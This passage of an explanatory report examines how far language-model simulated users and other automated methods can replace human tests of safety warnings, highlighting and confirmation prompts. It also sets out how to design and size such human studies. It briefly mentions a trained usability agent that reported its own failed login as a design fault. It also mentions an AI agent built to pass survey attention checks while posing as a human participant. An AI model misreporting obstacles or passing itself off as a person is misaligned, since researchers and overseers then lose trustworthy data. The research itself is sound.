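In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks based on how often an agent had completed them with simulated customers. They picked three tasks at each success rate of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, so the average was 50%. With American participants, the agent completed 45.2%. A team that compared only the two averages would have thought the simulation was nearly right.

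The averages were close because large errors cancelled out. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with people 31% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39% of the time with people. Ignoring direction, the average gap across difficulty levels was 15.1 points. Some of this gap would exist even with a perfect simulator, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs of each. A task that the agent failed all five times partly through bad luck would look harder than it was.

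The simulation was also less accurate for some groups. Among American participants, the average gap was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the Black speakers, 39.4% of the time compared with 50.6% for the white speakers. A company that tested only with simulated customers could miss that difference.

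Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people. In most of the failed conversations with people, the customer had done something the agent couldn't recover from, such as misunderstanding the task or completing only part of it. A team working from the simulated failures would probably focus on making the agent carry out instructions more accurately, when many real customers needed help giving the right instructions.

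*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), a much larger study, compares 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks in shopping and air travel. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, completing up to 77.8%. The simulated customers made its work easier by giving complete details early and staying cooperative when it made mistakes. Nearly half of GPT-4o's messages contained polite language, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

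The researchers combined six measures of similarity into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.9 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Much of the index concerns style, such as how polite or talkative a customer is, so a low score doesn't prove that testing a design with that simulator will give the wrong result.

A simulator can sound unlike a person and still predict the outcome well. One of the six measures is the gap in the agent's success rate between two groups of users, averaged across tasks of different difficulty. That gap was 6.9 points between groups of people and 8.8 points for MiniMax-M2.5, which is almost as good, although MiniMax scored only 67.4 on the full index. GPT-5.1 scored higher on the index, at 70.9, but had a gap of 33.1 points. With 31 simulators to compare, the best result is probably partly due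 to luck, so MiniMax might do worse on a new set of tasks. Still, this is among the most encouraging results for simulated users, but the researchers needed the human data to find out which simulator to trust.

The people in both studies were also role-playing from written instructions. The orders and flights weren't their own, so they may have made some mistakes because they cared less than real customers would.

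### Patients who explain themselves too well

The medical trial by Bean and colleagues is the closest of these comparisons to the painkiller example. Participants had to work out from a medical scenario what might be wrong and where to seek help. The chatbots named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly, but people using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%. These people also chose the right level of care in fewer than 45% of cases, and they did no better on either measure than people using their usual sources.

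The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients, which named a relevant condition about 61% of the time. This was closer to the human result than testing the chatbot alone, because some information was lost in the simulated conversations too. But the simulation reproduced only a little over half of the drop from the chatbot-only result to the human result. A company that relied on the simulated patients would have expected its chatbot to help far more people than it did.

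People often left out important symptoms, and they didn't always act on correct suggestions from the chatbot. A model playing a patient has the whole scenario in its prompt and tends to pass all of it on. On the painkiller page, a real person with a headache might not think their blood thinner was relevant, but a simulated user described as "a 67-year-old on a blood thinner" would probably mention it in the first message. The chatbot might then give the right answer, and the test would miss the situation the warning was meant for.

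### Too little variety and exaggerated differences

Several of these studies show the same distortions. The most common is that simulated people are too alike. A model tends to give the most likely response for the person described, and may give it in all of a hundred runs. Suppose 5% of people would take the aspirin despite a warning. If the model always gives the typical response, no simulated user will take the aspirin, and the warning will appear to work perfectly.

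Increasing the randomness of the model's output doesn't seem to fix the lack of variety among simulated users. In *What Would GPT Click*, changing the setting that controls randomness had no significant effect on the distribution of clicks. More detailed personas can even reduce variety. On a question in SP-ABCBench about shredding personal documents, 461 of 759 simulated people gave the highest possible answer when their personas described a general attitude to privacy. When the personas were written for that questionnaire, 754 did, and hardly any of them mentioned not owning a shredder.

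Too little variety within groups can also exaggerate the differences between them. For example, if 55% of experienced users and 45% of beginners would check an answer, a model that gives every member of a group that group's most common response would show all the experienced users checking and none of the beginners. A 10-point difference would become 100 points. Wang and Hu cite research by Chen and colleagues that found inflated differences between demographic groups in simulated surveys, and their own results include an example of the same problem. After strong wording, people relied on the AI 6.8 points more in college mathematics than in law, while the difference among users simulated by Qwen 32B was 68.5 points.

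Simulated users are also often too cautious or too cooperative, depending on the test. In the sign-up test, some refused to give real information whatever the page showed, while the simulated customers in τ-bench were more patient and helpful than people. Phi and Qwen 0.5B went to opposite extremes on the same questions. Because the errors change direction between models, personas and tasks, a correction worked out on one test, such as subtracting 20 points from every result, may make the results of the next one less accurate.

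Li and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be worse at imitating people in some situations because they reason too well. People make many privacy decisions quickly while trying to do something else, and a model that carefully considers every risk will behave differently. This might explain why larger models didn't do consistently better on the paper's tests. The pattern probably isn't general, since more capable GPT models mostly simulated customers more realistically in the τ-bench comparison.

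### When a simulation reaches the right conclusion

An inaccurate simulation can still lead to the right decision when one answer is well ahead of the others. Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents*, published in October 2026, compares 604 technology and design professionals with 120 simulated ones from a commercial platform. Both groups read a description of a kind of work and named the professional field it belonged to. About 70% of the people and 84% of the simulated professionals used a term related to "UX" (user experience). The difference was statistically significant, but both surveys led to the conclusion that no other name had replaced UX.

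The simulated professionals gave far fewer distinct answers than the real ones, so the simulated survey would have been a poor way to discover less common names for the field. The platform also sometimes reworded the question, which the researchers could not control, and this may account for part of the difference. Nielsen Norman Group sells training and consulting in user research, so it had no obvious incentive to find that the simulation reached the right conclusion.

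This was a single question about terminology, and most people gave the same answer. The simulation overstated the share who gave it by 14 points, which didn't change the majority answer. If only 45% of people had used a UX term, the same error would have made the simulation show a majority using one.

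## Where automated substitutes for user tests have worked

Designers could predict some results of user tests decades before language models existed. One of the oldest methods estimates how long a practised person will take to complete a routine task.

### Timing skilled work

The keystroke-level model, which Card, Moran and Newell introduced in 1980, splits a task into small actions and adds up their times. *A Guide to GOMS Model Usability* describes it as the simplest of the GOMS models, which are named after the goals, operators, methods and selection rules they use to describe a task. The model uses average times from experiments: about 0.20 seconds for pressing a key or mouse button, 0.40 for moving a hand between keyboard and mouse, 1.10 for pointing with the mouse, and 1.35 for preparing mentally for the next action.

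Suppose that someone has just typed a question into the painkiller page and has to click a button before the answer appears. The user moves a hand to the mouse, prepares, points and clicks:

0.40 + 1.35 + 1.10 + 0.20 = 3.05 seconds

If pressing Enter also works, the user only has to prepare and press a key:

1.35 + 0.20 = 1.55 seconds

A designer can therefore estimate, without recruiting anyone, that clicking will take people 1.5 seconds longer per answer than pressing the key. The calculation doesn't show whether they will read the message before confirming.

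The same times can help explain what people did in the field. In Akhawe and Felt's browser data, 47% of the Chrome users who clicked through an SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds. Pointing and clicking would take 1.30 seconds, leaving at most 0.2 for reading and deciding, much less than the model's time for a single mental step. Some users' pointers were probably already near the button, but many of these users must have decided after barely looking at the text.

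The keystroke-level model assumes that users know the interface, are doing a routine task and make no mistakes. More elaborate GOMS models can handle overlapping actions. *Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993) used one to compare two workstations for toll and assistance operators at the telephone company NYNEX.

They drew each call as a chart of perceptual, mental and physical actions, each with a duration in milliseconds, and linked two actions if one had to wait for the other. The length of the call is the length of the longest chain of linked actions, so saving time elsewhere doesn't shorten it. For example, if the operator presses a key during the four seconds a customer takes to read out a card number, removing the key press saves no time, because the operator still has to wait for the customer. Adding a key press after the customer has finished makes the call longer.

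The models predicted, contrary to expectations, that operators would be slower on the new workstation. A four-month trial covering more than 70,000 calls confirmed the prediction. The models also correctly predicted that the difference would depend on the type of call. *Project Ernestine* estimates that the slower calls would have cost NYNEX almost $2 million a year.

In *GOMS Meets the Phone Company*, an earlier analysis of the same work, Gray, John and colleagues found that some supposed improvements to the operators' procedures made calls longer. They concluded that an analysis at the start would have led the company to redesign the task instead of the workstation.

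Project Ernestine is probably the clearest case of a model showing that people's expectations about an interface were wrong. But operators follow much the same steps hundreds of times, and the model only had to predict how long those steps would take, not whether an operator would decide to skip one.

### Checking what is on the page

Some checks don't predict a decision at all. Instead, they test whether a page meets a condition that people need before they can use it. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for making websites usable by disabled people, include a formula for the contrast between text and its background:

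contrast = (luminance of the lighter colour + 0.05) ÷ (luminance of the darker colour + 0.05)

Luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and ordinary text needs a contrast of at least 4.5 with its background. Pale grey footer text with a luminance of 0.32 on a white page fails, because adding 0.05 to each luminance and dividing gives a contrast of 1.05 ÷ 0.37, or about 2.8. Software can check this instantly without a new user test because the threshold already draws on research into how much contrast people with moderately poor eyesight need.

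A failed contrast check is more informative than a pass. A footer that people can't read can't help them, but people may never look at a footer even if its text is black on a white page, which gives the maximum contrast ratio of 21:1.

Automated checkers also find only some accessibility problems. A checker can tell that a picture has no text description, for instance, but may not detect that a description is wrong. In 2017 the UK Government Digital Service built a web page with more than 140 deliberate barriers and ran a range of checkers on it. The best one found about 40% of the barriers, and 29% were not found by any of them. In 2021 Deque, which makes a popular checker, reported that automated tests found about 57% of the problems in a large set of its audits. Its figure is higher partly because it counted every occurrence of a problem, which gave more weight to common faults that software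 detects easily, such as poor contrast.

Researchers train visual saliency models on eye-tracking records to predict which parts of an image will attract attention, and the models show their predictions as a heat map over a new design. These maps come closer to measuring whether people notice a warning than a model judge's grade does. However, people look at different things when they are trying to finish a task than when they are looking freely at a picture. Someone searching for a dose might skip a red box that a saliency map correctly marks as standing out.

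Tappability models predict whether people will expect part of a screen to respond to a tap. In 2019, Amanda Swearngin and Yang Li trained one on crowd workers' judgements of mobile app screens. When the model predicted that people would see an element as tappable, it was right about 90% of the time, and it found about 87% of the elements that people saw as tappable. A designer could use such a model to check whether the pharmacist's phone number looks like a link, but not to predict how many people would ring it.

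Model judges are also well suited to checking whether a page or conversation contains something it should. New York's companion chatbot law requires a notice that the user isn't talking to a human. Ordinary software can check when each notice appeared, but a language model is more useful for deciding whether unusual wording counts as a notice. The transcript contains all the information the judge needs to decide this.

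The judge still needs testing, because even a small error rate can produce many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations lack the notice. A judge that catches 98% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others would report 98 real violations and 198 false ones. About two thirds of its reports would be wrong, but a person could read 296 conversations instead of 10,000 and still find nearly all the violations. The company would then know whether it had displayed the notices, but not whether they had helped anyone.

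### Forecasting the results of experiments

Language models have had their most impressive success at predicting human decisions in survey experiments, where researchers show people different messages and compare their answers. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans. The experiments covered 119,330 participants and 469 effects, and the original researchers had registered their plans in advance.

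Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical Americans and the messages and questions from each experiment, and had it predict how each person would answer. They calculated treatment effects from these answers as they would with real participants. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 for an earlier version of the study, so the predictions accounted for about 72% of the variation in the real effects.

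*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that the correlation was just as high for unpublished studies that couldn't have been in GPT-4's training data, so GPT-4 could not have remembered all the answers. Much of this work used GPT-4, now an old model, so current models may do better.

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the study that GPT-4's estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. A correlation doesn't measure this error. If three messages changed people's opinions by 2, 4 and 6 points, and a model predicted 4, 8 and 12, the correlation would still be perfect.

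A team could try to fix the exaggeration by halving every forecast, but that would worsen forecasts from a model that underestimates effects, as Mistral Small did with confident wording.

The forecasts also correlated less strongly with the 606 effects in a second collection of 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments at once. The correlations were again comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One likely reason for the drop is that megastudies often compare many attempts to change the same behaviour, and their effects may differ very little. A team choosing between twenty wordings of a warning has the same problem.

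Bickley also reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with people's forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. This suggests that GPT-4 and the forecasters made somewhat different mistakes, unlike the model judges of web pages, which mostly made the same mistakes as each other. GPT-4 predicted the responses of white and Republican samples somewhat more accurately than those of other groups, so a company that relied on its forecasts could end up with a warning that worked less well for those other groups.

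### Why field results and mixed effects are harder

Evidence on field experiments is less consistent. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* reports that GPT-4's predictions correlated weakly with the results of field experiments. But in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested models on 276 economics field experiments, and *The AI interviewer*, which reviews this research, reports that the models were about 78% accurate.

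These findings are based on different measures. Chen and colleagues scored whether the model predicted an experiment's conclusion, while a correlation also depends on predicting which effects were larger. Their experiments also came from well-known economics journals, so a model may have read about some of the results, an advantage it would not have when predicting a company's unpublished test of a warning.

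Although accuracy averaged 78%, Chen and colleagues found that it was close to zero for about 18% of the conclusions. The model had particular difficulty with experiments on complex social matters such as ethnicity and social norms. A team couldn't detect such a failure by rerunning the model, because it would keep giving the same wrong answer.

Models are also worse at reproducing interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another. Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. According to *The AI interviewer*, the simulations reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Interactions are often harder to reproduce with people too, so the use of a model may not explain the whole difference.

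This matters for safety interfaces because a good one should produce an interaction, reducing overreliance more than it raises underreliance. In Bo and colleagues' logic test, highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 18 points and of right answers by 14. A model could have correctly predicted that highlighting would make people rely less on the AI, yet missed the 4-point difference between the two effects. The designer needs to know that difference, and it is harder for a model to forecast.

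### Models trained on what people did

Developers can also train a model further on records of human behaviour. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) did this with 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies the model had not seen, its predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of people's answers than before this training. When the training data included some conditions from a study, its predictions for that study's other conditions improved by 71%.

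Squoosh, Dooskin's company, took a similar approach with UX-1, an open-source model it trained further on records of people browsing websites. UX-1 compares two pages by simulating 1,000 shoppers on each. Pasula and colleagues tested it on the same 318 past A/B tests as the general-purpose models.

| System | Outcomes predicted correctly | Average error in predicted lift |
|---|---|---|
| UX-1 | 84.0% | 1.4 points |
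| Qwen3 Next 80B | 61.6% | 3.8 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.8% | 4.1 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.9% | 3.3 points |
| Always predict that the new version wins | 43.1% | |

Lift is the percentage change in the share of visitors who take the desired action, such as buying something. The company doesn't report how large the real lifts usually were, or how large the error would be for a model that always predicted no change, so it's hard to tell whether an error of 1.4 points is small. But UX-1 was clearly more accurate than the general models. It also gave the same answer in both page orders 95% of the time, so it showed much less position bias.

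The results are very good for a team deciding what to test first. UX-1 favoured the new version in 126 of the tests, and the new version won 118 of them. A random choice of 126 tests would have included about 54 winners. A team that ran only the tests UX-1 picked would have missed 19 other winners.

There are several reasons to wait for independent confirmation. Squoosh evaluated its own product. The tests are private, so outsiders can't repeat the evaluation, and the company doesn't know how many of the websites also appeared in UX-1's training data. Squoosh also left out 94 tests that had lasted 21 days or less. It chose that limit before scoring the models, so it didn't pick it to flatter the results, but UX-1 might do worse on shorter tests.

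The accuracy is also high considering how much luck affects an A/B test. Companies often plan a test with 80% power, which means the test will detect the effect they are looking for, if it exists, only four times in five. Even a forecaster who knew the true effect would be wrong about one in five such tests. UX-1 nevertheless identified 55 of the 68 inconclusive tests. This may be legitimate, because long tests can include enough visitors to reduce the role of luck, and Squoosh gave every system the planned number of visitors for each test. A trial on tests that haven't started yet would be a better check than reanalyzing old ones.

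One of UX-1's mistakes involved a pop-up. The model predicted that the new version of the page would do better, but the original won. The company doesn't say whether the new version added, removed or changed the pop-up, so we can't learn much from this case about how people respond to one. All the tests measured sales or similar actions, so they don't show whether UX-1 can predict if people will reject bad advice.

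Pasula and colleagues cite another encouraging result. Benomar, Łajewska, Perelli and Mansour used simulated users with data-based personas to predict the results of 40 A/B tests, and got the direction of the effect right 75% to 90% of the time, depending on what the test measured. With only 40 tests, a score of 75% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 60% to 86%. As Dooskin's study showed, always guessing that the new version wins can also score about 75% if most new versions did win, so the figures are hard to judge without knowing how many won.

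Training an agent to rate usability has been harder. For *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, researchers had a coding agent build 879 working copies of popular websites, then add faults to some of them. This produced 1,707 damaged versions that broke design rules such as giving users feedback after each action. They trained other agents to explore the sites and score the undamaged copies higher than the damaged versions.

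On websites outside the training data, the best agent scored 0.632 at telling originals from damaged versions, where 1 is perfect. Before training, it scored about 0.38, which the researchers describe as worse than chance. It scored 0.607 at predicting which of two sites designers preferred, but the designers often disagreed with each other, so no agent could have done very well.

The improvement mostly disappeared on real websites. Three researchers graded the agent's criticisms from 0 (invented) to 1 (valid). Training raised the average from 0.44 to 0.62 on the artificial sites, but only from 0.37 to 0.39 on the real ones. The agent sometimes failed to get past a login check and reported this as a fault in the design. A coding agent could easily insert the faults used in the training data, but it can't create a record of people ignoring a warning.

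### What the successful methods have in common

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers have little guidance on when simulated participants can support conclusions about people. The successes suggest some conditions, but they are too few to prove that those conditions are the right ones.

The successful cases all had a well-defined outcome. Project Ernestine predicted seconds per call, the contrast checker compares a ratio with a threshold, and the A/B tests each had one main measure. "Usability" is much vaguer, which may be one reason both designers and trained agents had trouble with it.

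The process behind the outcome was also fairly regular. Practised operators went through similar steps on every call, and the limits of human eyesight are the same on every website. Survey experiments are less regular, but every participant reads the message and answers a question about it straight away. They don't have to notice the message while doing something else, or keep following it for months.

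The methods drew on plenty of human data from similar situations. Keystroke times came from experiments on computer users, and UX-1 learned from people using websites. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in place of the participants in twelve published studies and found that, without suitable data, even new models can be poor at predicting the size of effects.

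Finally, researchers compared the predictions with human results that they hadn't used to make them. Favorable reviews from a tool's users can't replace this comparison. In an evaluation of *UXAgent* (2025), a system that sends simulated shoppers through a real website, five professional researchers examined the records of 60 simulated shoppers. They found the records "very helpful" for improving a study plan but said the shoppers were "not like real humans". Their responses are good evidence that the tool can help someone prepare a study, but not that a study with real people would have the same result.

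### How close safety measures come to meeting these conditions

| | Well-defined outcome | Regular process | Human data from similar designs | Checked on new designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Yes, if testers know when the danger is real | Partly, but it depends on the setting and on repetition | Millions of decisions, but few designs | Not yet |
| Uncertainty highlighting | Yes, if testers know which answers are wrong | No, results change with the task | A handful of experiments | Not yet |
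| Confirmation steps | Yes, if testers know which requests are dangerous | Time cost is regular, but attention is less so | Large company logs, but few designs | Not yet |

A model that predicts which warning will work has to learn from differences between warnings. Browser makers have recorded tens of millions of responses to warnings, but many responses can come from only a few designs. Google's experiment on its new SSL page, for example, recorded more than 16,000 warnings but compared only four designs, so it offers four examples to learn from. UX-1's developers, by contrast, had 318 comparisons just for testing.

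Browser makers could eventually meet the conditions, because they change their warnings over the years and can assign the changes at random. They would have to keep many more variants than the one they release, and hide some of the results from the model until it had predicted them. It would be best to start with malware warnings, since they are nearly always correct and clicking through one is usually a mistake. A model that succeeded there would still need new tests before anyone used it for chatbot disclaimers, which appear far more often and usually accompany good answers.

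Uncertainty highlighting is the furthest from meeting these conditions. It helped people researching cars but did little for people solving logic questions, and in computer code it worked only if the highlights fell on the right words. Researchers don't yet know enough about which tasks it suits to say what counts as a similar case.

However, a team can automate part of the work on highlighting. Given a set of answers with known errors, software can count how many errors the highlighting covers and how many highlighted words are wrong. If most of the highlighted words are correct, the team can reject the design without showing it to anyone. As with the contrast check, a failure is decisive, but a pass doesn't show whether people will look up the highlighted words or simply distrust the whole answer.

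Automated substitutes have the best prospects for confirmation steps, especially in coding agents. The keystroke-level model already estimates reasonably well how long these steps take. Users answer many permission prompts, so a company could quickly compare dozens of designs. Anthropic's test with deliberately dangerous commands shows how to get a clear outcome, which approval rates alone wouldn't provide. A company could repeat that test across many prompt designs, train a model on the results from most of them, and check whether the model predicts how many dangerous commands people block with the rest. The test would also need safe commands, to measure underreliance.

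Such a model would also have to predict how people's attention declines over a session, so the training data would need to include long sessions as well as many designs. When a company changed the agent to ask less often or about different things, the company would have to check the model's predictions against people again.

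## How to run a human test and where models can help

Suppose a company wants to know whether highlighting makes the painkiller page safer. A model may help it choose the colours or wording, but the company still has to test what users do. The experiments described so far suggest how to set up such a test, and several show what goes wrong when a step is missing.

### Setting up a test of one design

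The team first needs an outcome it can observe. For example, participants could use a mock online pharmacy to buy remedies for a fictional relative who takes a blood thinner. Anyone who buys the aspirin after reading the chatbot's wrong answer has accepted that answer. Asking people whether they trust the answer isn't enough, because trust can fall without any change in behaviour.

Participants should have a reason to be on the page other than inspecting it. For example, they might have to deal with a list of a relative's ailments on a fixed budget. The instructions shouldn't mention warnings, and participants should be able to move on whenever they like. Some of the experiments made them wait until they had had time to read everything.

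Most of the chatbot's answers should be right. Each participant could ask 20 questions over two weeks and get one wrong answer each week. This 10% error rate may still be higher than a real product's, but it is much more realistic than 50%. The 18 right answers let researchers measure underreliance and give participants time to get used to the highlighting. Software should choose the highlights exactly as it would in the product, including any mistakes. If the researchers marked each error by hand, they would be testing a better design than the company can build.

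Researchers should randomly assign each person to the plain page or the highlighted one and keep them on that page for the full two weeks. They should then count everyone in the group they started in, even people who later skipped sessions. Otherwise a design that drove careless people away would seem to make users more careful.

Two weeks is a compromise, because the students in the experiment with Android permission notices grew less careful over three weeks. The warning should also appear about as often as it would in the product.

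The team should recruit extra participants from the groups most likely to be harmed, such as older people, people who read poorly and people who take blood thinners. An average result can fail to show that a warning works for confident readers but confuses everybody else.

Finally, the researchers should preregister the study, which means publishing the main outcome, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis before they collect any data. Readers then know which result to take most seriously when a study includes many tests, as Bo and colleagues' did. The plan should also state how much extra underreliance the team would accept, because they may be tempted to set that limit after seeing the results.

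### How many people the test needs

Suppose that people accept 30% of wrong answers on the plain page, and that the team wants to be able to detect a fall to 24%. The usual formula, for one decision per person, is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that a design with no effect would produce a significant difference only one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so that the test would detect a real fall of this size four times in five. With the numbers filled in:

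7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1824) ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 855

The test therefore needs about 855 people per group, or 1,710 in all. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a fall of three points instead of six would take roughly four times as many people. To detect the six-point fall among people on blood thinners alone, the team would need 855 such people in each group. If one person in ten took the drugs, each group of 855 would include only about 86 of them.

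Getting several decisions from each person helps, but less than it might seem, because one person's decisions resemble each other. Yazan and colleagues found that some people checked every answer and others checked none. If each person makes m decisions, and r is the correlation between them, then:

people per group = decisions needed × [1 + (m − 1) × r] ÷ m

If each person sees two wrong answers and their decisions on the two have a correlation of 0.2, the team needs 855 × 1.2 ÷ 2, or 513 people per group. The 0.2 is an assumption that a pilot would have to check. For a firm answer about the second week alone, the team needs 855 people per group, because each person contributes only one decision.

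Measuring underreliance may take a larger sample than measuring overreliance. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% in the share of right answers that people reject takes about 3,830 decisions per group. If each person sees 18 right answers and the correlation is the same, that means about 940 people per group. In the permission experiment, 32 of 134 students dropped out. At that rate, the team would have to recruit about 1,230 people per group to finish with 940.

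### Why twenty variants cost so much

A designer might have twenty versions of the highlighting to compare. If each person makes one decision, testing all twenty and a plain page takes 21 groups of 855 people, or 17,955 people in total.

Even that is too few, because with so many comparisons some variants could look good by luck. If none of the twenty had an effect, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one showed a significant improvement, assuming independent comparisons. A simple correction divides the 5% significance level by twenty, which raises the required sample to about 1,630 people per group, or 34,000 in all. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) uses $5 per human response as an illustrative price. At that price, the full comparison would cost about $170,000, compared with $8,550 for the test of one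 design.

The larger study still wouldn't reliably identify the best variant. If two variants led people to accept 24% and 22% of wrong answers, telling them apart would take about 6,900 people in each group. Most teams would do better to test a few quite different designs.

### Objections to tests on people

Cost and delay are the most common complaints about human tests. In an article from Stanford (2025), the researcher Jacy Anthis calls research on people "time-consuming, expensive, and hard to replicate". This is true of comparing twenty variants, but much less true of a single test. A company with millions of users can assign a few thousand of them to a new design in an afternoon. Measuring habituation takes weeks because it develops over that time.

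Online panels also don't represent everyone, and a warning may work differently on people who have never done an online study. Recruiting from the product's own users fixes much of this problem. Simulated users don't solve it, because they have also been less accurate for some groups than for others.

People may behave differently if they know that someone is watching. Researchers worry about demand characteristics, the cues that lead participants to do what they think the researchers want, and about satisficing, which is giving the first answer that seems good enough. Both groups being compared are watched, so some of the distortion cancels out, but some may remain. If participants read warnings more carefully than they would at home, the study will overstate the warnings' effect. But observation can also make people less careful, as it seems to have done with browser warnings. Hiding the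 purpose of the study and recording actions instead of asking questions both help. The best check is a smaller test in the live product.

A newer problem is that some participants may be AI agents rather than people. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. This shows that such cheating is possible but doesn't measure how common it is. In a milder form of the problem, real participants use AI to help write their answers. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found that 34% of the participants they surveyed on one research platform said they had done this for open-ended questions. In *Bots, deepfakes and fake identities are sabotaging user research*, Neuss (2026) warns that impostors now threaten user research too, but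 this is an opinion piece and doesn't establish how common they are.

The damage depends on what the bots do. If 20% of participants were bots that behaved the same on both pages, a six-point effect would shrink to 4.8 points, and the team would need about 1,340 people per group instead of 855. It would be worse if the bots read and obeyed every warning, because the warning would look better than it is and the team wouldn't know that its study was partly simulated. Attention checks no longer offer much protection, so it makes more sense to recruit known customers, test some people in person and pay for fewer, better-verified participants, even if each response costs more.

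The remaining objection is ethical, because a test of overreliance has to show people wrong advice. Using a fictional patient removes most of the danger, and the researchers can correct every planted error at the end, as Zheng and colleagues did in their experiment on clarifying questions. Researchers should tell participants beforehand that the chatbot may be wrong, but not which answers are wrong, because that would ruin the test. Nobody should plant medical errors in a live product. The company can instead compare two designs it has good reason to think are safe, and watch how people respond to the mistakes the model makes on its own. Skipping the test also raises an ethical problem, because the company would then be trying the design on all its users without measuring the results.

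### Using models to find faults in the study

Models can help before the first human participant arrives. In *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) gave draft studies to 50 simulated participants with varied backgrounds and kept the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. A second model then searched the reasoning for signs that the participants had understood a question in different ways.

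One survey asked people how often they had come across AI-made content in the past month. Some simulated participants answered "rarely" because they doubted they could recognize it, and others answered "often" because they thought they could. The question mixed up exposure to AI content with the ability to spot it. Another researcher's survey about phone access in Ethiopia asked people who said they had no phone whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. The researcher had already found similar problems in the field.

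This use of simulation avoids the main weakness of simulated users, which is that their answers may not match real people's behaviour. They don't need to match here, because a question with two incompatible readings is flawed even if only a model notices. A team could check the instructions for the pharmacy task the same way. For example, "Choose what you would do next" might mean the next click or the next day.

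Hazra and colleagues compared their system with a pilot of six paid participants and with a single model that only read the study. Only two of the six people offered any criticism. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average quality of the criticisms was 2.44 for the system, 2.31 for the plain model and 1.53 for the people. The first two scores weren't significantly different, but the system found 49 errors worth raising that the plain model missed, and missed 11 that the plain model found. Four of the researchers rated the criticisms, and the system used a newer Claude model to write its criticisms than the plain comparison did, so simulation may account for less of the system's advantage than these figures suggest.

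Researchers also need to sort the system's criticisms. When twelve experienced researchers tried the system on their own studies, they carried 58% of the criticisms they reviewed into a revision. They lowered the system's severity ratings four times as often as they raised them, and five said the review took longer than working alone.

A dry run can catch more mechanical faults. In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) turn a study's written procedure into a program and send simulated participants through it, from the first screen to the final analysis. In a two-week study, this might reveal that the highlighting never loads for one group or that the software saves only the last purchase. Twelve social scientists tried the tool on published studies and thought it would be useful for preparing new ones, but stressed that the simulated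 results couldn't replace evidence from people.

### Using models to narrow the field

Models can also reduce the number of designs that need testing on people. Hullman and colleagues call this approach "simulate-then-validate": researchers use the simulation to choose what to study next, then base their conclusions on the human results. If the team used a model to narrow the twenty variants to three, it could test those and the plain page with about 1,140 people in each of four groups, after correcting for three comparisons. That would take about 4,600 people instead of 34,000.

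Using a model to narrow twenty designs to three is worthwhile only if it keeps the good ones. Three designs chosen at random would include the best one 15% of the time, so the model has to do better than that. It is sensible to also test one of the rejected designs, chosen at random. If it does as well as the designs the model selected, the team has reason not to trust the model's screening next time. The team should also ignore the model's estimates of effect sizes. When Liu and colleagues reran twelve published studies with simulated participants, the best score for matching effect sizes was 0.29, where 1 would be perfect.

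A company with a live product can start a test from a model's predictions and rely more on human results as they come in. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) describes an earlier system called LOLA that does this for online content, shifting visitors towards whatever real people click on. This would suit wordings whose effects appear at once. If a warning's effect fades over time, the system might send most users to the design that worked best at first.

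### Correcting predictions with a smaller human sample

Researchers may want to add simulated responses to the human ones to increase statistical power. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) calculates the possible increase. With a modest effect and 100 people, a study would have about a 52% chance of a significant result. Adding 1,000 simulated responses would raise the calculated chance above 99.9%.

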